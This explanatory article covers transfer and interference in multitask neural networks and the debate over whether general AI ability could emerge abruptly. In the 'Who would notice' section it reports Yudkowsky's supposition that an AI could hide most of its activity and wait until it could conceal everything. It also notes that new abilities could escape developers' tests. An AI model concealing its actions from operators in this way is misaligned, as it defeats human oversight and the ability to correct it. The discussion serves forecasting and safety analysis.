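# Positive and negative transfer in multitask models, and whether broad AI competence arrives suddenly

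## What transfer and interference are, and what it means for generality to be sudden

Multitask learning means training one machine learning model on several tasks at once. The extra tasks can make the model better at a given task than training on that task alone would, which researchers call positive transfer, or worse, which they call negative transfer or interference. The field began with small networks that had a handful of outputs, but its questions now apply to language models trained on web pages, code and scientific text together.

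The balance between positive transfer and interference matters for AI forecasts as well as for engineering. AI systems could become competent in one field after another, or in many fields within a short time. Strong positive transfer would make the sudden change more plausible, while strong interference would mean that developers have to add competence one field at a time. Governments, companies and safety researchers would have less time to prepare for a sudden change.

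### How one network learns several tasks

A neural network is a long formula that turns an input, such as an image or the start of a sentence, into an output, such as a label or a guess at the next word. The formula contains adjustable numbers called parameters, from thousands in small networks to billions in large language models. The number of parameters is the usual rough guide to a network's capacity, meaning how much it can represent.

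Training starts from random parameters. For each batch of examples the training program computes the loss, a number that is large when the outputs are far from the right answers. It then computes the gradient, a list of how much the loss would change if each parameter rose slightly, and moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

Here θ stands for all the parameters, L for the loss and η for the step size. Training repeats this update many times.

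With several tasks, the loss is a weighted sum, L = λ₁L₁ + λ₂L₂ + …, with one term per task. The weights, or the share of examples that each task contributes, make up the training mixture. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, reports that the language model Beam was trained on 23.8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). About 35% came from English web pages, 35% from code, 24% from scientific and technical text and 5% from web pages in other languages. A group of related tasks, such as coding or one language, is called a domain.

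Because the tasks share parameters, an update that lowers the loss on code also changes the model's output on French. That change may make the French better or worse. When the gradients of two tasks point in opposing directions, a step that helps one hurts the other.

### Transfer as a difference from a baseline

Much of the vocabulary goes back to *Multitask Learning* (Caruana, 1997), which compared networks trained on one task with a network trained on nine. The single-task networks learned only to predict the steering direction from a simulated image of a road, a single line of 32 pixels. The joint network learned steering from the same images, along with eight extra tasks such as locating the road's centre and telling whether it had one lane or two. All nine tasks shared one layer of 16 internal units. The joint network's steering error was 0.058, against 0.069 for the best of four sizes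 of steering-only network, a reduction of 16%. The benefit came from the content of the extra tasks rather than from a side effect of having more outputs, because it disappeared when Caruana shuffled the answers to those tasks among the images so that they no longer matched.

A single-task baseline is a network that learns only one task, like Caruana's steering-only networks. Transfer is the difference in performance between the joint model and that baseline, so its size depends on which baseline the researcher picks. The joint network's improvement on steering was 16% over the best of the four steering-only sizes and 28% over their average. On another of the nine tasks, judging the brightness of the area beside the road, the joint network was 2.7% worse than the best single-task network (not a statistically significant difference) and exactly level with the average one.

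Wang, Dai and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing and Avoiding Negative Transfer*, turned the comparison into a formula. Let A be a training method, T the data for the task of interest, S the data from elsewhere, and R the expected error on the task. Negative transfer occurs when

R(A(S, T)) > R(A(∅, T))

where ∅ means that the method gets no outside data. The same method has to stand on both sides. If a researcher compares a joint model with the best single-task method anyone has devised, a gap may reflect the method and have nothing to do with the data. Wang and colleagues add that the result is relative to how much data the task already has. With almost none, the baseline is so weak that nearly any outside data helps. With plenty, data from even a slightly different source can hurt.

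A single difference in scores can also hide transfer and interference that occur together. *Disentangling Transfer and Interference in Multi-Domain Learning* (Zhang, Hayes and Kanan, 2021) therefore measures them separately by counting test items. Suppose a single-task model answers 60 of 100 items correctly, and a joint model answers 54 of those 60 and 12 of the other 40. The net gain is 6 points, but by the paper's measures interference is 10% (6 of 60 lost) and transfer is 30% (12 of 40 gained). Two single-task models that start from different random parameters would also disagree on some items, so part of each figure is due to chance. Both words still usually refer to the net difference.

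### Matching the baseline

A formula that specifies the training method still doesn't specify how large the baseline should be or how long it should train. In the invented example below, one network learns tasks A and B in equal parts, and three researchers each compare it with a different model that learns A alone.

| Model | Parameters | Examples of A | Compute | Error on A | Verdict on joint training |
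|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint model (A and B) | 100 million | 10 million | 1 | 20% | |
| A alone, same task data | 100 million | 10 million | ½ | 22% | Positive transfer |
| A alone, same total compute | 100 million | 20 million | 1 | 18% | Negative transfer |
| A alone, same total model size (one half-size network per task) | 50 million | 10 million | ¼ | 24% | Positive transfer |

Each of the three researchers has made a valid comparison. Matching on task data tests whether B's examples add anything to a fixed stock of A's, which matters when A's data are scarce. Matching on compute tests whether training on B is a better use of that compute than more training on A. Comparing against half-size networks suits an engineer who has a fixed amount of memory to divide between tasks. *Flexible Multi-task Networks by Learning Parameter Allocation* (2019) describes an experiment of this last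 kind. With the total number of parameters held constant, sharing them improved performance on two nearly identical tasks and hurt it on two unrelated ones.

In published research too, the choice of baseline can determine whether a result counts as transfer or interference. *ATLAS* (Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues, 2025) uses two baselines in one study of language models. Its transfer score takes a model trained on 42 billion tokens of a target language and measures how many tokens a model split evenly between that language and another needs to reach the same loss. The score is zero at 84 billion, since the two-language model has by then seen just as much of the target language. If it needed only 70 billion, the score would be (84 − 70)/42, or +0.33, which is positive transfer. *ATLAS* also compares models of equal size after equal total tokens. On that comparison, the two-language model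 in the example would show interference, because at 42 billion tokens it has not yet reached the one-language model's loss.

OpenAI's researchers faced the same choice with Whisper, a speech recognition model, in *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (2022). Only 65% of the compute in joint training on many languages and tasks went to English speech recognition, so they adjusted the comparison with English-only models for that share. After the adjustment, small joint models did worse than English-only ones and the largest did better. The largest joint models were slightly ahead even without the adjustment, which makes that result more reliable than one that depends on it.

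Some studies use no single-task baseline. *How code helps different tasks?* (2026) measures transfer as the change in a model's score after additional training. A developer can use this to judge whether the training was worth doing, but the change includes any benefit that further training of any kind would have brought, and it can't be compared directly with results from experiments like Caruana's.

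### Packing, helping and generalising

People who call a model general may mean any of three things. One is packing, where a single network performs many tasks, each about as well as a separate network would. In *Understanding and Improving Information Transfer in Multi-Task Learning*, Wu, Zhang and Ré (2020) prove that this can happen without any transfer. In their simplest case, each task needs one unit of width in the shared part of the network. If the shared part is at least as wide as the number of tasks, an optimal solution exists in which every task gets the same answer it would have got alone. Narrowing the shared part forces the tasks to use common features, and then they can help each other or interfere. Packing is convenient, but Caruana said the purpose of multitask learning was "not to reduce the number of models that must be learned". The dispute over Gato, a network that DeepMind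 trained in 2022 on hundreds of game, robot and language tasks, is partly about whether it did more than packing.

Transfer includes helping and generalising, but not packing. Helping, which Caruana measured, means that training on one task improves performance on another task in the training mixture. Generalising means succeeding at a task that was absent from training.

Measuring transfer to a task the model has not trained on needs a different baseline, because a single-task model with no examples of its task can only guess. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2020) point out in *A Survey on Negative Transfer* that the gap in Wang's formula may be impossible to compute without labelled data for the target task. Researchers can instead compare models trained on different sets of other tasks. Siboni and Rostami (2026) did this in *A helps B while B hurts A*, using eight types of exercise drawn from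 neuroscience papers. Each run used 6,000 examples, divided equally among the chosen types and excluding the type under test, so adding a type left fewer examples of the others. They found that transfer between two types can be positive in one direction and negative in the other. On a model with 32 billion parameters, including definitions in the training mix instead of an average exercise type raised accuracy on questions that combine several facts by 5.3 percentage points, but including those questions instead of an average type lowered accuracy on definitions by 1.2 points.

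Their results also bear on task diversity, meaning how many different tasks the training data contain and how widely they are spread. On the same model, the specific exercise types in a mixture accounted for 77% of the variation in accuracy on mixtures left out of the fit, while the number of types alone accounted for 11%. The number of tasks is thus a poor measure of diversity, at least at this scale. The experiment used at most seven types from one narrow subject, so it cannot show what happens when a model trains on thousands of tasks.

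### What changes suddenly

A common yardstick for jumps in technology comes from *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, an essay on artificial general intelligence by the research group AI Impacts. It measures a jump by how many years of progress at the previous rate would have produced the same improvement. Chess programs, for instance, gained a little over five years' worth of progress at once in 2007. Using the yardstick requires choosing what to measure, and a system's loss, its success rate on a task and its usefulness can behave quite differently.

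If a task has ten steps and one error spoils the answer, a model that gets each step right with probability p completes the task with probability p¹⁰. As p rises from 0.7 to 0.8, 0.9 and 0.99, success at the whole task rises from 3% to 11%, 35% and 90%. This effect is central to a dispute that *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts. Wei and colleagues reported in 2022 that some abilities stayed at chance level in smaller models and appeared suddenly past a certain size. Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the scoring could create the jump, since the underlying loss kept falling smoothly. Their reply explains where such a jump comes from, but a user who needs all ten steps still experiences one. A tester who tracks p could anticipate it.

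Averaging, by contrast, hides jumps. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, split a model's loss among groups of similar examples and found frequent abrupt gains beneath a mostly smooth overall curve. Many small jumps look smooth when added together if they happen at different times. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes Ganguli and colleagues making a similar point, that general performance is predictable but performance on a particular task can change abruptly. Breadth can therefore grow gradually even when single skills improve suddenly, and it jumps only if many of those gains coincide. They could coincide if many tasks depend on the same skill.

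Usefulness can jump even when technical performance improves gradually. In AI Impacts' example, boats improve a little at a time until one can reach the next island. The group considers this a weak reason to expect a jump in value, because people who foresee a large reward just past a threshold will spend heavily to get there, which offsets much of the gain. It acknowledges that this argument is theoretical but supports it with the example of nuclear weapons, whose explosive power per unit of mass jumped while their cost-effectiveness did not obviously do so.

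### Sudden along which axis

The shape of a curve also depends on whether the horizontal axis shows model size, the amount of data, the number of tasks, training steps, calendar time or successive public releases. Whisper's developers trained models of one size on growing amounts of audio and scored their translations into English on a scale where higher is better. The score was 0.2 with 3,400 hours of audio, 7.9 with 13,600, 13.9 with 27,200, 19.2 with 54,500 and 24.8 with 681,000. In the middle of this series, the score rises by five or six points with each doubling of the data, which is close to a straight line if the axis counts doublings. If the axis shows hours instead, nearly four-fifths of the rise falls within its first twelfth and the rest of the curve looks almost flat. In the same models, the error rate on English speech fell steadily from 30.5% to 9.9%, with no initial stretch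 near zero ability.

Calendar time adds another factor, the speed at which developers move along the other axes:

gain per year = gain per doubling of compute × doublings per year

Suppose a model's score rises three points with each doubling of compute. If compute doubles once a year, the score rises three points a year. If a company doubles its compute five times in one year, the score rises fifteen points that year, even though the relationship between score and compute is unchanged. A laboratory that improves its models every month but releases them once a year will also appear from outside to advance in jumps. A change during training may take only hours and be over before anyone outside the laboratory hears of the model. Most experiments on transfer vary model size or the number of tasks, so a threshold where performance changes sharply in their results does not by itself imply an abrupt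 change in calendar time.

Sudden generality is a rise in competence across many domains that is large compared with the earlier trend and fast compared with the time people need to respond. A rise can meet one condition without the other. The LessWrong discussion *slow takeoff is a terrible term for maybe even faster* argues that smooth progress could take less calendar time than "slow" suggests. The time people have to respond is the warning time, the interval between the first detectable sign of a capability and its arrival at a level that matters. A steady trend that goes from the first sign to that level in four months leaves less warning time than a jump worth five years of progress that ends well short of it.

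## The argument that broad ability could arrive abruptly, and the case against it

In 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), debated on a blog whether AI progress would be sudden or gradual. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Hanson expected a gradual change like the Industrial Revolution, in which each invention became the starting point for others. In *Takeoff speeds*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2018) made a new case for gradual change. MIRI (2021) published Yudkowsky's comments on that essay, followed by a long written exchange between him and Christiano.

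The case for an abrupt arrival comes down to four premises:

1. Competence in many domains rests on the same underlying skills.
2. Those skills bring little benefit until they pass some threshold.
3. Once they pass it, many domains improve together and quickly.
4. Developers and outsiders do not observe closely enough to see the change coming.

If all four hold, the result is sudden generality with little warning time. Shared skills without a threshold would give broad ability that grows gradually. A threshold that people can see approaching would still produce a jump, but they could prepare for it. Different observations bear on each premise:

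| Premise | Evidence for | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| Shared skills | Training in one domain raises scores in distant ones | Each domain needs its own data, and gains stay inside it |
| A threshold | Scores on unfamiliar tasks stay flat as models grow, then climb sharply | Weaker models have proportionally weaker versions of the same ability |
| Joint improvement | Gains in many domains fall within the same few months | Gains in different domains are years apart |
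| Poor observation | Large rises surprise the developers who run the tests | Earlier measurements predicted the rise |

### One ability or many

The argument for shared skills starts from the human brain. Rob Bensinger, in MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023), defines general intelligence as whatever lets people do astrophysics and category theory (a branch of abstract mathematics) even though evolution never selected for either. In Yudkowsky's version, brains that evolved for chipping stone axes and outwitting rivals turned out to be good enough to design nuclear plants. Bensinger grants that a narrow system could in principle perform open-heart surgery in an ordinary, messy operating theatre, or match good scientists across a whole field. But he expects developers to find a general reasoner that can do these things before they find a narrow system that can, much as evolution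 did.

The history of AI gives some reason for doubt. People once thought that logic, planning, strategy games, language and art each required a general core of intelligence, but engineers then built systems for them one at a time. Language models complicate this objection because a single model can now do many of these things. Yudkowsky said in 2021 that this breadth was shallow because it came from absorbing patterns in enormous datasets and did not reach far beyond them. If he is right, these models are closer to packing many skills together than to generalising, and only success in domains missing from the training data would support the premise. A correlation between scores in different domains is also ambiguous, because the cause could be "deep", such as shared skills, or "contingent", such as developers working on every domain at once.

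A more extreme form of the premise is that intelligence is one simple algorithm, which somebody might discover in a single step. AI Impacts replies that people have discovered many simple things, yet large jumps in technology are rare. The group would want a strong reason to think that intelligence is unusually simple, and evidence that very simple inventions tend to cause jumps.

### Humans and chimpanzees

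Yudkowsky's main evidence for a threshold is the difference between humans and other apes. By his estimate, chimpanzees have at least 95% of the human brain's machinery, yet they have had far less than 10% of humanity's effect on the world. Evolution adds only a few genes at a time, so he infers that a small change in design must have given humans ability in many domains at once.

Christiano answers that evolution did not optimise chimpanzees for usefulness, and a trait that nobody is optimising can change abruptly when circumstances change. AI developers optimise for usefulness directly and will adopt general skills as soon as those skills help. AI Impacts similarly replies that evolution selected for short-term physical and social success, and that it is unclear whether humans are disproportionately better than earlier hominids by that measure. An engineer aiming at human-like achievements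 could therefore probably have built something humanlike but somewhat worse with a chimpanzee-sized brain.

Yudkowsky objects that Christiano's reply explains away the human case without offering anything in its place. Different selection might produce a different path, but that path need not be smooth, and the human case shows that some designs allow a small change to bring a large gain in breadth. Richard Ngo also examined Christiano's reply, in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, and found it disappointing that such an influential argument had received so little engagement. In a related discussion, *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals)*, one participant thinks that simple changes probably could have made chimpanzees much better at accumulating culture, and asks whether human developers would really overlook such changes. That depends partly on whether developers will optimise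 for the right thing. Christiano's reply is strongest for abilities that earn money or raise test scores even in a weak form. If a weak version of an ability does neither, developers have little reason to select for it, and the ability could still appear abruptly.

Another explanation attributes the human jump to culture rather than to changes in individual brains. *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope, 2023) compares evolution with learning during a lifetime. Animals in each generation learn a great deal, but almost all of it disappears when they die, and evolution only slightly shifts the traits of the next generation. Culture let humans keep what they had learned, so knowledge began to accumulate far faster than genes could change. *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* says that, on this account, larger or better brains still brought continuous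 gains, and the sudden change came from removing one bottleneck. The human case would then be a precedent for AI only if AI development has a similar bottleneck left to remove. However, general reasoning and culture seem to have emerged at around the same time in humans, which makes it hard to tell how much each contributed.

### Ruthenis's threshold

In *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* (2023), Thane Ruthenis argues that a system either has general intelligence or lacks it, with nothing in between. Ruthenis places the threshold at the ability to build new abstractions and reason with them. For example, a chess player can treat a long series of moves as one strategy, and an economist can treat a mass of traders as a market. Each abstraction has its own rules and can be used to build further abstractions, so a mind that can keep doing this can in principle model anything.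 Ruthenis compares this ability to Turing-completeness, the property that lets a computer carry out any possible computation given enough time and memory. A machine that falls just short of it lacks that capacity entirely.

Ruthenis thought that the language models of 2023 lacked this ability, though they seemed to have it. For example, a model given the line "vulpnftj = -1" and asked for 3 + vulpnftj answers 2, although that variable name almost certainly never appeared in its training data. Ruthenis attributed this to procedures with blanks in them, which the model learned in training and fills in as needed. These range from simple ones for naming a variable to elaborate ones for doing philosophy. A system that could write new procedures could use each one to build the next, so its ability would grow through its own thinking, without further training.

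One reader of *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* doubted that the threshold for general intelligence still lies ahead. Some extremely simple systems are Turing-complete, the reader argued, so the threshold might be just as low, and neural networks might have crossed it by 1995. Another reader asked why an AI that crossed the threshold would be more dangerous than a human, since humans have crossed it too. Ruthenis agrees that nearly all humans have general intelligence, but the essay argues that developers may have scaled up everything else beforehand, so the first AI to acquire the missing ability would have far more computing power and training than it needed.

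Progress could also be smooth even if the property is all-or-nothing. The procedures a model learns could become steadily more general until the model passes Ruthenis's threshold, with no jump in performance at that point. Crossing the threshold would start a new feedback loop, but to change the trend, that loop would have to be much more powerful than existing ones, such as researchers using AI to build better AI. Ruthenis replies that thinking is faster than experimenting. If existing data contain enough information to determine undiscovered scientific laws, an AI could work them out without waiting for new measurements. This is more plausible for mathematics, which needs no experiments, than for medicine.

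### Whether weaker versions come first

Christiano's general argument against a threshold is that a slightly worse version of a technology is easier to build than the full version, so competition usually leads somebody to build it first. If a company could raise some sum of money to train an AI capable of taking over the world, he argues, then six months earlier someone could almost certainly have profited by raising half that sum to train an AI that could merely transform the world.

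Yudkowsky accepts that there will be forerunners but denies that their effects will be in proportion to their skill. His model is a nuclear chain reaction, in which each generation of neutrons is k times as large as the one before. After 10,000 generations, the reaction has shrunk to about 1/22,000 of its starting size if k = 0.999, but has grown about 22,000-fold if k = 1.001. When AI helps to improve AI, a tiny difference in skill could likewise determine whether improvements die out or compound. Christiano also expects compounding, but thinks its early stages will be slow enough to see. He argues that if one system could improve itself explosively in a day, a system from years earlier could have done it in a month. He expects AI to double the overall speed of AI research, double it again perhaps six months later, and again three months after that.

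They also disagreed about AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players. Yudkowsky regards it as a small technical step that broke the trend in results. Christiano estimates the jump at a few years of progress and puts it down to a large laboratory entering a field where individual programmers had set the records. He expects such jumps to become rarer as investment grows, because competitors will already have found the easy improvements. He says he would move towards Yudkowsky's view if total research spending went from $100 billion in all of history to $1 trillion in a single year. Yudkowsky objects that the money may go to the wrong place, noting that the Wright brothers built their aeroplane while almost all spending on transport went elsewhere.

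History gives a rough idea of how common large jumps are. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports on 38 technological trends that AI Impacts examined. Ten events clearly advanced a trend by more than a century of progress at its earlier rate. One was the development of nuclear weapons. Weight for weight, conventional explosives had taken about a thousand years to go from half the power of TNT to twice its power, and the first atomic bombs had about 4,500 times its power. Large jumps occurred at an average rate of 0.1% per trend per year but accounted for 14% of all progress. If AI research squeezes decades of ordinary progress into a few years, the yearly rate would understate the risk of a jump, and the 14% figure would matter more. Both figures are probably too high for technology in general, because AI Impacts picked many of the trends after somebody suspected a jump.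 Another survey, *A prior for technological discontinuities*, found big jumps in 12 of 50 technologies and estimated that about four would meet AI Impacts' stricter standard.

Grace concluded that large jumps were more common than she had previously thought, which weakens but does not overturn the older AI Impacts essay's claim of an "extremely low base rate". The two AI trends in the set, chess and image recognition, had no substantial jumps, but two is a very small sample. Bensinger objects to such statistics on the grounds that every invention takes something from zero to one, and that this step matters little for a word processor but enormously for general reasoning. AI Impacts answers that an ability that important would also cause a jump in some older and broader measure, such as the ability to turn resources into profit, and that jumps in those measures are rare.

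### Passing human ability in many fields

Bensinger expects AI to overtake human scientists as soon as it can do science in general, or very soon after. In about a year, Go programs went from being unable to beat the weakest professionals in a match to being unbeatable by the strongest. MIRI lists several reasons to expect the same in science: people can hold only a few things in working memory, evolution never adapted their brains to research, and software improves with more hardware. Any one of these advantages might be enough, so AI would stay near human level long enough for society to adjust only if none of them took effect in that time.

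Christiano expects AI to move slowly through the human range on many tasks. AI Impacts sees no single moment at which AI starts to outcompete humans, because people differ widely in skill and a machine's advantage varies from task to task. People can also do the parts of a job that a machine does badly, which spreads the change over a longer period. The ease of copying software would make an existing jump larger, but it doesn't create one. A developer can run a million copies of a new system within days, but if those copies replace a million copies of something slightly worse, the improvement is small.

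### Who would notice

Even developers who test their models carefully might miss the change that Ruthenis describes. The new reasoning ability could form inside a model while older procedures still produced nearly all of its behaviour, so tests would mostly measure those procedures. Testing the model on a new board game would not show whether it had the new ability, because the game might be similar enough to two familiar ones for the model to blend their strategies. Ruthenis expects the new ability to take over at about the time the model becomes significantly smarter than people.

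Yudkowsky gives other reasons why there might be little warning. An AI that could hide 95% of what it was doing would have reason to wait until it could hide everything, so operators might never see a clumsy first attempt. Regulation and slow adoption could also keep powerful systems out of the economy, so that they barely affect growth figures.

A threshold can hide progress from people who watch only one measure, as happened with the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic. According to Grace, the Wright brothers' plane of 1903 flew at about 30 miles per hour, roughly the speed of the fastest ocean liners of 1909. Planes then gained speed faster than ships did, but none could yet fly across the Atlantic, so the record for crossing it rose only as fast as ships improved. In 1919 a plane made the crossing at about four times the record speed of a liner. Grace finds the same pattern in the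 first intercontinental missiles and points out that anyone following the speed of rockets could have forecast that jump. AI developers could forecast a jump in AI ability in the same way if they knew which skill to track. Ruthenis worries that they do not know, and that without much better tools for examining a model's internal workings they would not recognise the skill when it appeared.

### Why transfer and suddenness are separate questions

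Positive transfer can make many domains improve together, but it does not determine how fast they improve. Suppose that a model's score in domain i is

sᵢ = dᵢ + t·g

where dᵢ is the part that comes from training on that domain, g is the level of a skill that all domains share, and t is the strength of transfer. If g rises by one point a month, transfer adds t points a month to every score. A larger t makes the rise steeper, but it remains steady. Broad ability jumps only if g itself jumps, or if the scores become useful only past some threshold. Transfer then decides how far the jump spreads: a 20-point jump in g adds 16 points to every domain when t is 0.8 and only 2 points when t is 0.1.

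Weak transfer does not rule out suddenness either. A company with enough money could train a model on fifty domains in the same few months and release the result all at once. An AI that was good only at AI research could help developers produce data and training methods for every other domain, so that competence spread through their work instead of through shared parameters. A low value of t in a small model is also compatible with both views, because t may be higher in a larger model. If shared skills help only past a threshold, transfer should look weak below it, and some experiments do find thresholds as task diversity increases.

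### What each side predicts

The two sides agree that AI could become extremely powerful, and they agree on much of what would happen first. Their expectations differ most clearly on these points:

| | Christiano | Yudkowsky and Bensinger |
|---|---|---|
| World economy | Output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within one year | Growth stays close to trend until AI breaks it abruptly |
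| Human-level performance | AI moves slowly through the human range on many tasks | AI passes human scientists immediately or very soon after it can do science in general |
| Forerunners | Earlier systems can do practically the same things, more slowly | A decisive prototype may have no forerunner that earned large sums |
| AI improving AI | Research speeds up in visible steps | AI may go from mediocre to great at improving itself within a month |
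| Income from coding assistants (predicted in 2021) | Soon reaches a starting level below $10 million a year, then doubles yearly | Either five years of stagnation or a massive leap in two would be unsurprising |

Christiano complained that Yudkowsky's view ruled out very little before the final jump, which makes it hard to test beforehand. Yudkowsky did say that if AI clearly caused the world economy to grow by 10% in a year, that would sound much more like Christiano's forecast coming true. He also warned that the decisive technology might bring no big jump on existing tasks, and might instead improve much faster on tasks that few people were working on. Christiano's view implies that transfer experiments should detect small gains on unfamiliar tasks early, and that these gains should grow with each increase in scale. On Yudkowsky's view, the gains could stay near zero through many such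 increases and then rise steeply in many domains at once.

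## Theory: why tasks in one network compete or help each other

Theoretical work on small networks shows when to expect gradual gains as models grow and when to expect sudden ones. It starts from two causes of interference between tasks. Tasks can push the same parameters in opposite directions during training, and a network can be too small to hold everything its tasks require.

### Gradient conflict

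A task's gradient has one number per parameter, so it can serve as an arrow, and the angle between two tasks' arrows shows how well their updates agree. Researchers usually report the cosine of that angle:

cos φ = (g_A · g_B) / (|g_A| |g_B|)

Here g_A · g_B means multiplying the two gradients entry by entry and adding up the results, and |g| is the length of a gradient. A cosine of 1 means the same update suits both tasks. At 0, a small step for one task leaves the other's loss unchanged, and at −1 the two updates point in opposite directions. Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, call two gradients conflicting when their cosine is below zero.

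Suppose a network has only two parameters, and task A's gradient is (3, 0) while task B's is (−1, 1). The cosine between them is about −0.71, so the tasks conflict. Ordinary joint training adds the gradients and steps against the sum, (2, 1). For a small step size η, this lowers A's loss by about 6η and raises B's by about η. The combined loss still falls, so the step is correct for the joint objective even though it hurts B. Yu and colleagues therefore don't treat conflict as harmful in itself, but expect damage when one gradient is also much larger than the other and the loss curves sharply. A step then lowers the dominant task's loss less, and raises the other task's loss more, than a linear estimate from the gradients would suggest.

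Their remedy, gradient surgery, removes from each conflicting gradient the part that points against the other. In the example, A's gradient becomes (1.5, 1.5) and B's becomes (0, 1). The combined step now lowers A's loss by 4.5η and B's by η. Gradients that do not conflict stay as they are. The method improved results by more than 30 percentage points on some problems in multitask reinforcement learning, which scores a model's own attempts and makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.

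Later work gives reasons to doubt that gradient conflict explains most interference. *Scalarization for Multi-Task and Multi-Domain Learning at Scale* (2023) counted conflicting pairs of gradients throughout training and found that they did not correlate well with the joint model's performance. *Recon* (2023) found that gradient surgery and similar methods made conflicts only slightly less frequent, and sometimes made them more frequent.

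Conflict also depends on the kind of training, so tasks that rarely conflict in a model's first stage of training can still conflict in a later one. Li, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *PiKE*, trained a language model with one billion parameters on six languages and one with 750 million on six domains of English text. The cosine seldom dropped below −0.1 between languages and was mostly positive between the English domains. Gradient surgery had little conflict to remove, and it did about as well as plain mixing. In reinforcement learning, however, Cai, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery*, found frequent conflicts between mathematics and chat in a model with eight billion parameters. Applying surgery separately to each module of the network raised average scores by 4.3 points on that model and 4.5 on another, compared with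 ordinary joint training.

### Limited capacity

Interference can also occur when gradients hardly conflict. *MoEMB* (2026) compared generalist and specialist models that turn images and other media into numerical codes. The generalists did worse, but gradient conflict between ten categories of task averaged 0.020 on a scale from 0 to 1 and never exceeded 0.112. The paper attributes the shortfall mainly to limited capacity. This is partly an argument by elimination, since low conflict at one point in training does not show what did cause the shortfall.

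Wu and colleagues prove that every task can keep its own answer if the shared part of the network is wide enough. Their proof also shows that if the shared part is only one unit wide, two tasks must use the same weighted sum of the inputs, which each task can only rescale or flip in sign. Tasks lose nothing by this if they have the same correct rule, up to scale, but tasks with unrelated rules have to compromise.

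Training on one task can hurt another even when their correct rules are similar. In one simulation, the correct rules of two tasks had a cosine similarity of about 0.96. Training on the second task helped the first when the inputs of both varied in the same directions. When the second task's inputs varied mainly in other directions, training on it hurt the first task until there were many second-task examples. Those examples carried little information about the directions that mattered for the first task, but they still changed the shared unit.

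Capacity therefore has a useful range, because tasks interfere when there is too little and stop sharing when there is too much. Wu and colleagues checked this on six text classification tasks. The best single-task networks had 1,205 units in total and averaged 82.6% accuracy, while the best joint network had 100 shared units and averaged 85.1%. Accuracy rose from 82.3% to 90.8% on one set of film reviews and from 73.2% to 78.7% on customer reviews, but fell from 85.7% to 78.7% on sorting questions by type. Sorting questions probably lost the most because it has little to do with judging opinions.

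The smaller network did better, whereas Whisper's joint training helped only in its largest models, probably because the data differed. A task with few examples gains from a narrow shared part because it has to rely on what the network learns from the other tasks. A large language model has far more data and many more tasks, so too little capacity is the greater danger.

Khan (2026), in *Capacity and Redundancy Trade-offs in Multi-Task Learning*, puts capacity and similarity into one inequality:

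information about all the tasks ≤ shared capacity + overlap between the tasks

The left side adds up, task by task, how much information the shared representation contains about the right answer. Suppose ten unrelated tasks each need one bit of information about every input. A shared representation that holds five bits can supply only half a bit per task on average. If all ten tasks have the same answer, one bit is enough for all of them. Adding unrelated tasks without adding capacity must eventually hurt performance on some of them, whatever the training method. Khan also proves, for a simplified statistical model, that a suitably scaled gradient cosine has the same sign as the correlation between two tasks' answers, so the cosine partly measures overlap. The inequality gives only an upper limit and doesn't determine which tasks get worse when capacity runs short.

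### Which features a network keeps

Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, answer that question for a simple network. Each of their tasks is a regression problem in which the network must predict several weighted sums of a random list of numbers. Each weighted sum is a feature of the task, and its strength λ is how much capturing it reduces the loss. Different tasks use separate parts of the input, so no feature serves two tasks. All the tasks share an encoder, which compresses the input to N numbers, where N is the network's width. Each task has its own decoder, which turns those N numbers into predictions.

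For any given encoder, it is easy to work out the best decoders. With those in place, the loss on a task is the sum of the strengths of the features that the encoder misses. Joint training weights each task by its frequency π, the share of examples that come from it. Missing feature j of task k therefore adds

uₖⱼ = πₖ × λₖⱼ

to the total loss. Huang and colleagues call this product the feature's utility. Since the encoder has room for N features, the lowest possible total loss comes from keeping the N features with the highest utilities, and their theorem proves that no blend of features does better. A strong feature can still miss out if its task is rare.

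A rare task with a single feature therefore has a critical width, equal to one more than the number of features with higher utility. Below that width, the network does better overall by using its last unit for a common task. A batch of rare examples may move the network towards the rare feature, but further training on common tasks moves it back.

Huang and colleagues tested the theorem by training networks of different widths on 32 tasks whose frequencies followed a power law, so that a few were common and most were rare. The losses matched the predictions, and training for up to ten times as long did not lower them further. In the simplest version, each task had one feature, so the theory predicted that the tenth most common task would need width 10, the twentieth width 20, and so on. The results fit this prediction, as far as the tested widths could show. In other runs, where the rare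 tasks also had more complex feature sets, frequency alone no longer predicted the order of learning, but utility still did.

### A rare task, worked through

Suppose a common task has frequency 0.95 and infinitely many features, where feature j has strength 1/j². A rare task has frequency 0.05 and one feature of strength 1. The common task's features have utilities 0.95, 0.238, 0.106, 0.059, 0.038 and so on. The rare task's feature has utility 0.05 × 1 = 0.05, so it ranks fifth.

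| Width | Common features kept | Rare feature kept | Loss on common task | Loss on rare task | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | No | 0.284 | 1 | 0.320 |
| 4 | 4 | No | 0.221 | 1 | 0.260 |
| 5 | 4 | Yes | 0.221 | 0 | 0.210 |
| 6 | 5 | Yes | 0.181 | 0 | 0.172 |

At width 5 the loss on the rare task drops from 1 to 0. The total loss falls by about 0.059, 0.050 and 0.038 over the three steps, so the step where the network learns the rare task doesn't stand out. Single abilities can thus appear sharply while the average improves smoothly. Even a researcher who tracked the rare task separately would see no progress up to width 4, and so would get no warning. Predicting the change in this example requires knowing the frequencies and strengths.

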